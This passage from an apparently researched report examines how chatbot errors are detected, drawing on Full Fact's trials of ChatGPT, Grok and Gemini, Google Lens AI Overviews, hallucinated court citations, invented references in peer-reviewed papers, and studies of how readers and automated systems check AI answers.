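The usefulness of fact-checking chatbots therefore depends on how many users receive the same error. One fact-check covers a million people who ask about the same false story and get the same false answer, but if each person gets a different wrong date, dose or eligibility rule, checking one of those errors helps almost nobody else. Both patterns occur, but only the companies have the conversation logs needed to measure how common each is.

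More staff would help with the first pattern but hardly with the second. In the network's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees. Even if the profession grew tenfold, there would still be 5,000 wrong answers for each fact-check, based on the middle row of the table.

### Full Fact asks the chatbots

Although users' conversations with chatbots are private, fact-checkers can ask the chatbots questions themselves. Full Fact began doing this as part of its routine work in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They asked again after publication.

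Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before the fact-checks were published and six from after. An error counts once even if several models made it, as when three models wrongly described the Ryanair picture as real. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication. The table shows how these were distributed and how many Full Fact lists as persisting.

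| Model | Wrong before the fact-check | Same error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted as genuine an AI-generated image of the Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission. ChatGPT described a clip from a video game as real footage of Israel's missile defences. Models also dismissed genuine footage as AI-generated, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with a video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates. Only six of the 33 entries from before publication were about words or documents alone. In one, Grok cited an unrelated lease decision by Manchester City Council as evidence about the preparations for a government office.

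Some answers improved after publication, and Full Fact describes ten of the 60 wrong answers as corrected. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, and so did both models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. Grok corrected its answer about the lease. It also stopped treating a fake picture of burning ambulances as real, and referred to Full Fact's article.

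Six errors persisted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still labelled the Artemis image a photograph. Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled the market fire AI-generated and identified a video of a September 2025 march as one from May 2026. Grok still identified two fake images as real, one of a cost-of-living protest and one of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Before publication, Grok also attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Afterwards, it dropped the quotation but wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

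That accounts for 16 of the 60 answers. The other 44 aren't on the list of later mistakes, so the chatbots may have answered those questions correctly later, but Full Fact doesn't say how many of them it asked again.

Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions it asked or how many correct answers it received, so the error rate can't be calculated. If it put 100 claims to all five models, 60 wrong answers would be an error rate of 12%. With 300 claims, the rate would be 4%. The figures for individual models aren't a fair ranking unless every model answered every question.

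Even if the rate were known, the sample would be unusual. Every claim in it was false or doubtful enough for a fact-checker to investigate, and the first round took place before Full Fact had published its article. The trial is therefore a good test of what happens while a rumour is spreading, but not a reliable guide to how a chatbot handles everyday questions.

It is also hard to tell how much the fact-checks improved the answers. Other news organisations may have debunked the same claims, and a model's answer can change from one day to the next for no visible reason. A fair comparison would include similar claims whose fact-checks Full Fact held back for a while. The best evidence that the fact-checks helped comes from corrected answers that used Full Fact's articles, such as Grok's answers about the ambulances and the Artemis image.

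OpenAI replied that it took the examples seriously but objected to the method. Full Fact had used the models through an API, which lets one program use another, so it hadn't tested the version of ChatGPT that consumers use. Its prompts also contained links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files. The second objection matters a good deal because 27 of the 33 original entries concern pictures or videos. If a model can't open a link, its description of the content is a guess, which might explain why ChatGPT identified an image of a political rally as a car boot sale. But people do paste links into chatbots, and if ChatGPT couldn't access the image, its answer should have made that clear.

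Google called the Gemini models "out-of-date" and the developer channel unrepresentative. The first objection applies better to the two 2.5 models than to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's latest generation. Google also reported that the same claims were "consistently debunked" on the Gemini website, but it tested them after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles debunking them were already online. The result is encouraging for people who ask after such articles appear, but it can't show how the website would have answered on the day a rumour appeared. X didn't respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

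One of the errors shows the limits of looking for known falsehoods. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about the mayor's policies, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A system that checked the reply only against the claim about William would have missed this error, which Full Fact found because a person read the whole answer.

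Full Fact has since started a more systematic test. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including factuality, timeliness and consistency. Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive civic questions no model repeated the central falsehood. But some models presented outdated rules as current, and several applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it, as in the hypothetical answer about prescriptions. Using fixed questions allows Full Fact to calculate how often the chatbots are wrong, which the trial did not, and repeating them daily shows whether the answers change. However, the test can find errors only on subjects that Full Fact thought to ask about.

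### When the fact-check already exists

The Independent's *Fact check* reported the results of a 2025 Full Fact test of what should have been an easier case. Full Fact took stills from misleading videos it had already investigated and searched for them with Google Lens, which looks for matching images online and sometimes places an AI Overview above the results. For at least ten of the clips, the Overview failed to recognise fake footage or gave false information about what the picture showed. In four cases it repeated the claim that Full Fact had debunked.

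One widely shared video supposedly showed asylum seekers landing at Dover. It appears to show a crowd on a beach in Goa, but the Overview described people "gathered on Dover Beach". Another Overview identified a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India aircraft that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025. For a clip of destroyed Russian warplanes that was almost certainly AI-generated, some Overviews identified the aircraft as F-82 Twin Mustangs, an American type retired in 1953. That error can't have come from the rumour, which was about Russian planes, so no fact-check of the rumour would have matched it.

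Google reproduced some of the errors. It blamed visual search results that included posts pairing the image with a false description, and said its Overviews rarely hallucinate. If Google is right, these were retrieval failures, like those that cause most errors in news answers. The system relied on the rumour even though the correct account was online. For the person searching, this is little different from a hallucination.

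Full Fact doesn't state how many searches it ran, so its investigation, like the later trial, can't be used to calculate an error rate. The investigation also found that the Overview changed from one search to the next, even for the same image. Full Fact discloses that it has received funding from Google, so it would have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

The errors could also affect fact-checkers' own work. Full Fact notes that Google Lens is often the first tool they use to verify footage. In the network's survey, 77.4% of organisations reported using AI tools for research or gathering information. Careful checkers go on to the original source, but a false summary at the top of the page still wastes their time and may lead them to look in the wrong place.

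### Where fact-checking works

Fact-checkers do best when a chatbot repeats a known rumour. They have already found the claim, judged it important and gathered the evidence, so they only have to recognise it in the answer. NewsGuard's tests all rely on this earlier work. Even if the chatbot rewords the claim, someone who knows the story can usually identify it in seconds.

Fact-checkers can also apply their ordinary process to Grok's replies on X, because users question Grok in public threads where others can read the answers. Full Fact has written about two errors in these replies. Grok misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. When the Metropolitan Police posted footage of people at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally, Grok mistook it for an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. A reply in a public thread has a date and a fixed address, other users can challenge it immediately, and a fact-checker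 can see how widely it has spread. Asking Grok for its evidence still helps little, but the other steps work much as they would for a human account.

Because of this visibility, Grok probably gets more bad publicity than a chatbot that makes similar mistakes in private. But visibility can't fully explain Grok's record. In its trial, Full Fact questioned all the models out of public view, and Grok still made about twice as many errors as any other.

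Search summaries fall somewhere in between. Nobody posts them, but a summary for a popular query may reach many people, and a journalist can see it by running the same search. Reporters and ordinary users found the errors about glue on pizza and Cwmbran's roundabouts this way. The method works less well when summaries vary between searches, as they did with Google Lens, or between countries, as they seemed to with the bees.

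A private answer can also become public later. Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have cited chatbots' responses to support claims that otherwise had no evidence. Once a broadcaster repeats an answer, a fact-checker can treat it like any other public statement, but the first user will have read it long before then.

### Do fact-checks help because chatbots read them?

Even if fact-checkers never see a private answer, their articles might prevent it from being wrong. A chatbot can draw on a fact-check from its training data or from a web search. In a data void, a single article explaining that an event never happened may be the only reliable page available. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases in which the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised it for him.

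NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found further evidence that data voids lead chatbots to make errors. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 responses. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true. The models rejected stories 93% of the time when at least one fact-checker certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked them, compared with 76% for stories that none had debunked.

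The 17-point gap is large, but it rests on fewer stories than the number of responses suggests. An overall rate of 81% implies that only about 30% of the responses concerned fact-checked stories, which is roughly 19 of the 63 stories if each had the same number of responses. Fact-checkers also prefer stories that are spreading, which newspapers are more likely to cover too, so a model might have learned the truth elsewhere.

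The preprint provides one piece of evidence that the fact-check articles themselves matter. When a fact-check appeared early enough to be in a model's training data, the model tended to use its specific vocabulary. A model that had learned only from general news coverage would be less likely to use those words. But this part of the analysis was exploratory. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly choose which of a set of similar fabrications to debunk, then compare models trained before and after.

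How much fact-checks help chatbots through web search depends on whether the system finds them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims much better when researchers gave them relevant summaries from a database of articles by the American fact-checker PolitiFact. Ordinary web search helped less. OpenAI's models improved moderately and often cited PolitiFact, but Google's models rarely found anything relevant. The database results suggest what fact-checks could achieve if chatbots reliably found them, though Google Lens, a real product, falls far short of that.

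A correction may also fix the direct answer without removing the falsehood's other effects. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on false content and then on truthful corrections. After one correction, about a capital city, a model again gave the right capital when asked directly, but its choices stayed near chance in a game where it had to use that knowledge. In another experiment, about Australian bushfires, models dropped an inflated figure for arson arrests but still produced accounts that featured arson arrests. The correction experiments used only one model, with three training runs for each condition, and deliberately inserted the falsehoods. Still, they suggest that asking a chatbot about a debunked rumour, as most audits do, can overstate how fully the fact-check has corrected it.

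None of this helps with errors that nobody has made before. A fact-check can teach a model that the Ryanair picture is fake, but nobody will publish one about an invented birthday or a wrong prescription rule given to one person. Fact-checks can also come too late. In Full Fact's trial, the models made most of their listed errors before the fact-check came out, when people are most likely to ask.

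### Fewer fact-checkers, and fewer subjects

The supply of fact-checks has been shrinking. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American programme, which paid fact-checkers to assess posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with notes written by users. The programme continued in other countries, but Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to the network's survey. In the same survey, 38.3% of organisations had cut full-time staff. Ryan's 2026 census counted ten new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

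The end of the American fact-checking programme has almost no direct effect on errors chatbots make in private conversations, because fact-checkers weren't catching those anyway. It does affect known rumours, because the programme was a major way of attaching verdicts to repeated claims in the United States. Each claim that goes unchecked also leaves chatbots with one fewer reliable page to draw on.

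So far the second effect is probably small on average. The number of tagged fact-checks fell by about 6% between the first five months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. If the whole 17-point gap in the preprint were due to fact-checks, and 6% fewer fabrications now received one, the models' overall rejection rate would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. If fact-checkers covered half as many fabrications, it would fall by about 2.5 points.

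Coverage of some subjects fell more than the average. The share of organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025. For historical claims it fell from 59.9% to 40.1%, and for technology from 58.4% to 43.1%. The network can't tell whether this reflects a lack of money or a deliberate choice. People ask chatbots about all these subjects, and a rumour that fact-checkers no longer check may leave the kind of data void in which chatbots do worst.

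AI companies pay little towards the fact-checks their products may learn from. Only 2.9% of the organisations surveyed had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. Almost all fact-checks are free to read, and 62.8% of organisations don't block AI crawlers, while 14.6% do. Blocking protects their work from unpaid use, but if a crawler complies, it also keeps their corrections from chatbots that might then repeat the rumours.

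## Do editors, courts, reviewers and readers notice?

A chatbot's false answer becomes easier to catch when the person who received it copies it into a court filing, a scientific paper or a newspaper. The text then has a named author who is accountable for it, and it is other people's job to read it critically.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge punished them for "doubling down" as well as for the original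 mistake.

A legal citation is one of the easiest parts of a chatbot's answer to check. It gives the parties, the court and the year, so anyone with access to a legal database can usually find out within minutes whether the case exists. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to look.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

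The database has columns for the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but none for who noticed the error. Individual cases show that either the opponent or the court can notice it. In a New York foreclosure dispute described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the defence's opening brief. The defence called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. Its appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

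In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, the court itself discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. It refused to make the offending lawyer pay the other side's legal fees because that side's lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* cites the case and calls checking an opponent's citations a strategic necessity and a professional obligation.

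People who file invented cases may not have meant to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

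### Why the count is not a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the number of errors made. Charlotin's database counts only errors that were caught. Its 2,334 cases would mean a detection rate of 90% if there were about 2,600 cases in total, caught or not, and 1% if there were about 233,000.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one known example for every 41,000 American cases, based on 955 examples and about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because some bad citations go unnoticed. Other errors may be noticed but never reach the database because the parties settle before the judge rules, the judge ignores the citation, or the decision never appears online.

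Charlotin's count also depends on which court records he can access. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that 1,116 of the 1,600 examples he had collected by then came from the United States, and he told Robert that American court records are more accessible than most. Totals also vary with what trackers include. A British tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

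Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. That share is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Even an exact count of the filings that chatbots helped to write wouldn't establish how many contain errors, since most might be accurate.

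Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI models, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. There is independent evidence that models have improved. Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely invented any.

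The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 cases in the database at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

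Errors may also be getting harder for lawyers to find. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes an American appeals court's warning that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that when a real case is cited for something it doesn't say, a lawyer who looks it up will find it, and it may seem relevant on a quick skim. Somebody has to read the decision properly to catch the mistake. This is still necessary with legal research products that retrieve real documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools.

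### Invented references in accepted papers

In peer review, specialists judge a scientific paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Several audits have checked papers that had gone through this review for references to works that don't exist.

| Papers audited | Number of papers | With an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
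| Three language-technology conferences, 2024–2025 | 17,842 | 295 | 1.7% |
| Biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | about 2.5 million | 2,810 | 0.1% |

The NeurIPS figures come from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analysed 100 invented citations that the AI-detection company GPTZero had identified. Each of the 53 papers had three to five expert reviewers, so at least 159 reviews failed to stop an invented reference.

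In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited the language-technology conferences for papers with hallucinated citations. Half of the papers they found were from the most recent conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the yearly rates from that audit, which rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

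Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published the biomedical audit in The Lancet in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 146,932 invented references would enter four large collections of papers in 2025, a much larger number reached by a different method. They searched scholarly indexes for the titles of 111 million references. Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above the rate from before ChatGPT.

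Both teams studied PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess there at 0.27% of references in August 2025. Papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so this comes to roughly 14 invented references per hundred papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* gives a rate of about 57 per 10,000 papers for early 2026, or 0.6 per hundred. The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, more than the twelvefold increase the Columbia team found since 2023.

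The Columbia team counted only references that its system classified as fabricated, and its result covers 97.1 million of the roughly 126 million references it scanned. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some references that failed to match for other reasons that have become more common since 2022. However, they consider their estimate conservative, and their method does miss some fakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue but entirely wrong authors, which a search for the title alone would not catch.

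### How much does peer review stop?

Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on papers on both sides of a check, so they could estimate what share of invented references gets through, which Charlotin's database can't show. The first check was moderation at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Rejected manuscripts had about 4.5 times as many invented references, relative to their length, as accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. The moderators weren't systematically checking reference lists, so they probably stopped many of the rest by rejecting papers that were poor in other ways.

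The researchers then traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Editors, reviewers and the authors themselves had together removed only about 15%. This could understate what reviewers notice, since a paper that a journal rejected over its references would have no published version to trace.

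Reviewers missed most errors long before chatbots existed. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the British medical journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three. Those were mostly errors of method, which reviewers are supposed to look for. At one minute each, a reviewer would need most of an hour to check that 51 references exist, and much longer to check whether they support the paper.

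An invented reference is harder to remove once it has been published. At the time of the Columbia audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. In one of these papers, 18 of 30 references were fake. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of nonexistent works have their own entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a reference may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm the work exists.

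Invented titles are still the easiest part of the problem to detect. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real papers for claims they don't make is more common and much harder to detect.

### A reading list and a government report

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten didn't exist, including *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a new novel by Isabel Allende. Readers noticed, and by 20 May pictures of the page had spread widely on social media. The freelance writer admitted to the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and hadn't checked the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the supplement, which came from the syndication company King Features. The Sun-Times newsroom had neither written nor approved it.

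Errors in a report by the consultancy Deloitte took weeks to become public. The Australian government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published it in July 2025. In August, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, alerted the press to references that didn't exist. He told the Associated Press he knew at once that one of them was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". It was a book attributed to a colleague, a professor of constitutional law, on a subject outside her field.

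Deloitte issued a corrected version in October. It disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. The firm also agreed to repay part of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations were still valid, while Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on such material.

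In both cases, outsiders caught the errors after everyone with a duty to check had let them through. The reading list's errors were caught sooner, probably because thousands of people could see the list, and many knew Allende's novels or could search for the title in seconds. Few people read the footnotes of a technical report on welfare compliance, but Rudge happened to know the supposed author's work.

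Other inventions came to light because people knew firsthand that they were false. In a 2026 article on Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, named five nonexistent EFF "experts" whom a website called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes a journal editor who took the unusual step of telling scholars that a manuscript had cited work they never wrote. One of the scholars, Sarah Richardson, had seen invented citations in students' work but was surprised to find one attributed to her.

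Readers are more likely to catch errors this way when the errors name someone. If the Deloitte report had misstated a compliance rate instead, no professor would have spotted the mistake by knowing what she had published. Automated screening can find invented references without depending on the right person to read the report, and GPTZero has continued to publicise them. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, covers a similar embarrassment at another large consultancy.

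### Do readers open the sources?

Most chatbot answers never reach an editor or a judge, so the user is the only person who could notice a mistake. The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

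People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. The two studies measured different things, and people who remember clicking often may be thinking of important questions. They also have little reason to open a source when they only want the time of a football match. Still, Agnoli and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that users rarely check AI Overviews against their sources.

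About half of the American adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true, according to Stanford HAI. Like the court database, the first figure leaves out errors that went unnoticed. If one answer in twenty contained a serious error, and errors were independent, someone who read 50 answers would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Many of those who report no errors have probably missed some.

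### Confident wording and reassuring links

Experiments suggest that an answer's wording affects whether people question it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

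In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more likely to be right. Changing the wording to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. This helps only when the model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right.

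Citations can mislead in a similar way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even if the researchers had picked them at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

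But links can help. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot also supplied sources. The two experiments are compatible if a link raises trust in people who only see it and corrects some of those who follow it. People rarely click links in ordinary use, so the first effect may be more common.

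### When the chatbot is the fact-checker

Some readers try to check doubtful claims by asking a chatbot. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps. More than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true, and some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline.

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did improve it. ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines and called some of them false. Its assessments did harm in two ways that accuracy on false headlines doesn't measure. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when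 it said it was unsure.

The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT. A current model that can search the web would presumably judge the same headlines far better, so the results are a poor guide to how many mistakes today's chatbots would make. They are still good evidence that people can follow a chatbot's mistakes.

Later work has found larger effects in both directions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate headlines accompanied by AI explanations, some deliberately deceptive. The deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest explanations did, or an incorrect label with no explanation. Explanations with faulty logic were less convincing, so some participants were evaluating the argument.

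Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in *@Grok Is This True?* that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity moved people's beliefs towards the verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that Grok had written the verdict, their reactions split along party lines. The effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs therefore depends mainly on how often the chatbot is right and whether people accept its verdict when it is.

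### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers usually judge a website by checking what other sources say about it rather than by studying it closely, a practice Wineburg and McGrew (2019) call *lateral reading*. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, they watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar sites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a professional logo or an official-looking address could fool them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to consult other sources, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

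The method can be taught. In a 2022 field study by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, high school students who had six lessons in it improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual classes.

Those studies tested websites, and checking a chatbot's answer requires a slightly different approach. A chatbot's reputation reveals little about whether any one statement is true, because the same chatbot can be right about one date and wrong about the next. The reader has to pick out the claim that matters and look for it elsewhere. The woman in Newcastle who was told that prescriptions are free could find the answer on the NHS website. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check, since both may rely on the same bad page.

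Searching can also backfire. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked people to search the web while judging recent news articles. Searching made them about 19% more likely to believe the false ones, and the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. These data voids also mislead chatbots, so a reader who checks an obscure rumour may find the same page on which the chatbot based its answer.

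The closest test of checking sources versus trusting a chatbot is an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). It asked 80 people to judge factual claims using passages retrieved from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation, or both. The explanations were quicker to use than the passages and produced similar accuracy overall, but people tended to follow the explanations even when these were wrong. Reading both was no better than reading the passages alone.

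## Can automated fact-checking detect chatbots' errors?

People judging only by the text miss most of a chatbot's errors. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, had ChatGPT write 100 news items by asking only for "a piece of news". ChatGPT had no current news to draw on, so it made up dates, names and quotations. Ten crowdworkers labelled each item as factual or nonfactual. On average, they spotted 9.6% of these unintentionally false items, compared with 40.7% of 100 false stories that people had written.

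GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better as detectors. GPT-3.5 detected none of ChatGPT's invented news items, and GPT-4 detected 10% of them, compared with 48.6% of the human-written stories.

The two sets differed in content as well as authorship. The human-written stories came from the fact-checker PolitiFact, which picks claims that have attracted attention, while an invented news item may sound unremarkable. Chen and Shu therefore also had ChatGPT write new versions of the human-written stories.

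| Version of the story | Spotted by people | Spotted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| New article based on the opening sentences | 21.4% | 22.0% |

Paraphrasing made little difference to how well people spotted misinformation. The new articles were much harder to spot, even though their prompt didn't ask ChatGPT to be convincing, so its usual news style seems to hide falsehoods. But people still spotted these articles twice as often as the invented news, so content probably matters too.

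Every item was false, so someone who labelled everything "nonfactual" would have scored 100%. The scores reflect how suspicious participants were as well as how well they could tell true from false. Chen and Shu also told participants to judge by reading alone. The 9.6% is good evidence that invented details look plausible, but it doesn't measure how many errors people would find if they looked things up. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is also long out of date.

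Most later studies have instead tested whether people can tell machine-written text from human writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) notes that they do little better than chance. It also notes that such tests confuse a text's source with its truth, since a machine's paraphrase of a true story isn't misinformation. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that greater suspicion didn't make people more accurate, and that fatigue lowered their detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points.

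The closest thing to a repeat for automated detectors had a very different result. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge 47 false news stories that it had written itself, and it recognised 36 as false. These stories were easier to catch because the researchers had built them around false premises, such as the dead basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining his old team.

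Misinformation is harder to detect automatically when true and false statements alternate. *D-SECURE* (2026) describes older detectors that could handle simple machine-written misinformation but not this mixture, and notes that newer models do better, especially with web search. Chatbots' answers often contain this mixture, so a checker has to examine each claim separately.

### Checking claims one by one

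An automated fact-checking system typically finds the claims that can be checked, retrieves evidence for each, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. If a fact-checker has already covered a claim, the system can reuse the verdict, but fact-checkers have never covered most chatbot errors.

Researchers developed automated fact-checking systems on claims made by people. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, has more than 185,000 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and checked against it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* notes that models trained on FEVER often react to how a claim is worded. AVeriTeC, from 2023, uses real claims from published fact-checks, with evidence from the web. In both datasets, somebody had already isolated the claim, and there was usually evidence to check it against.

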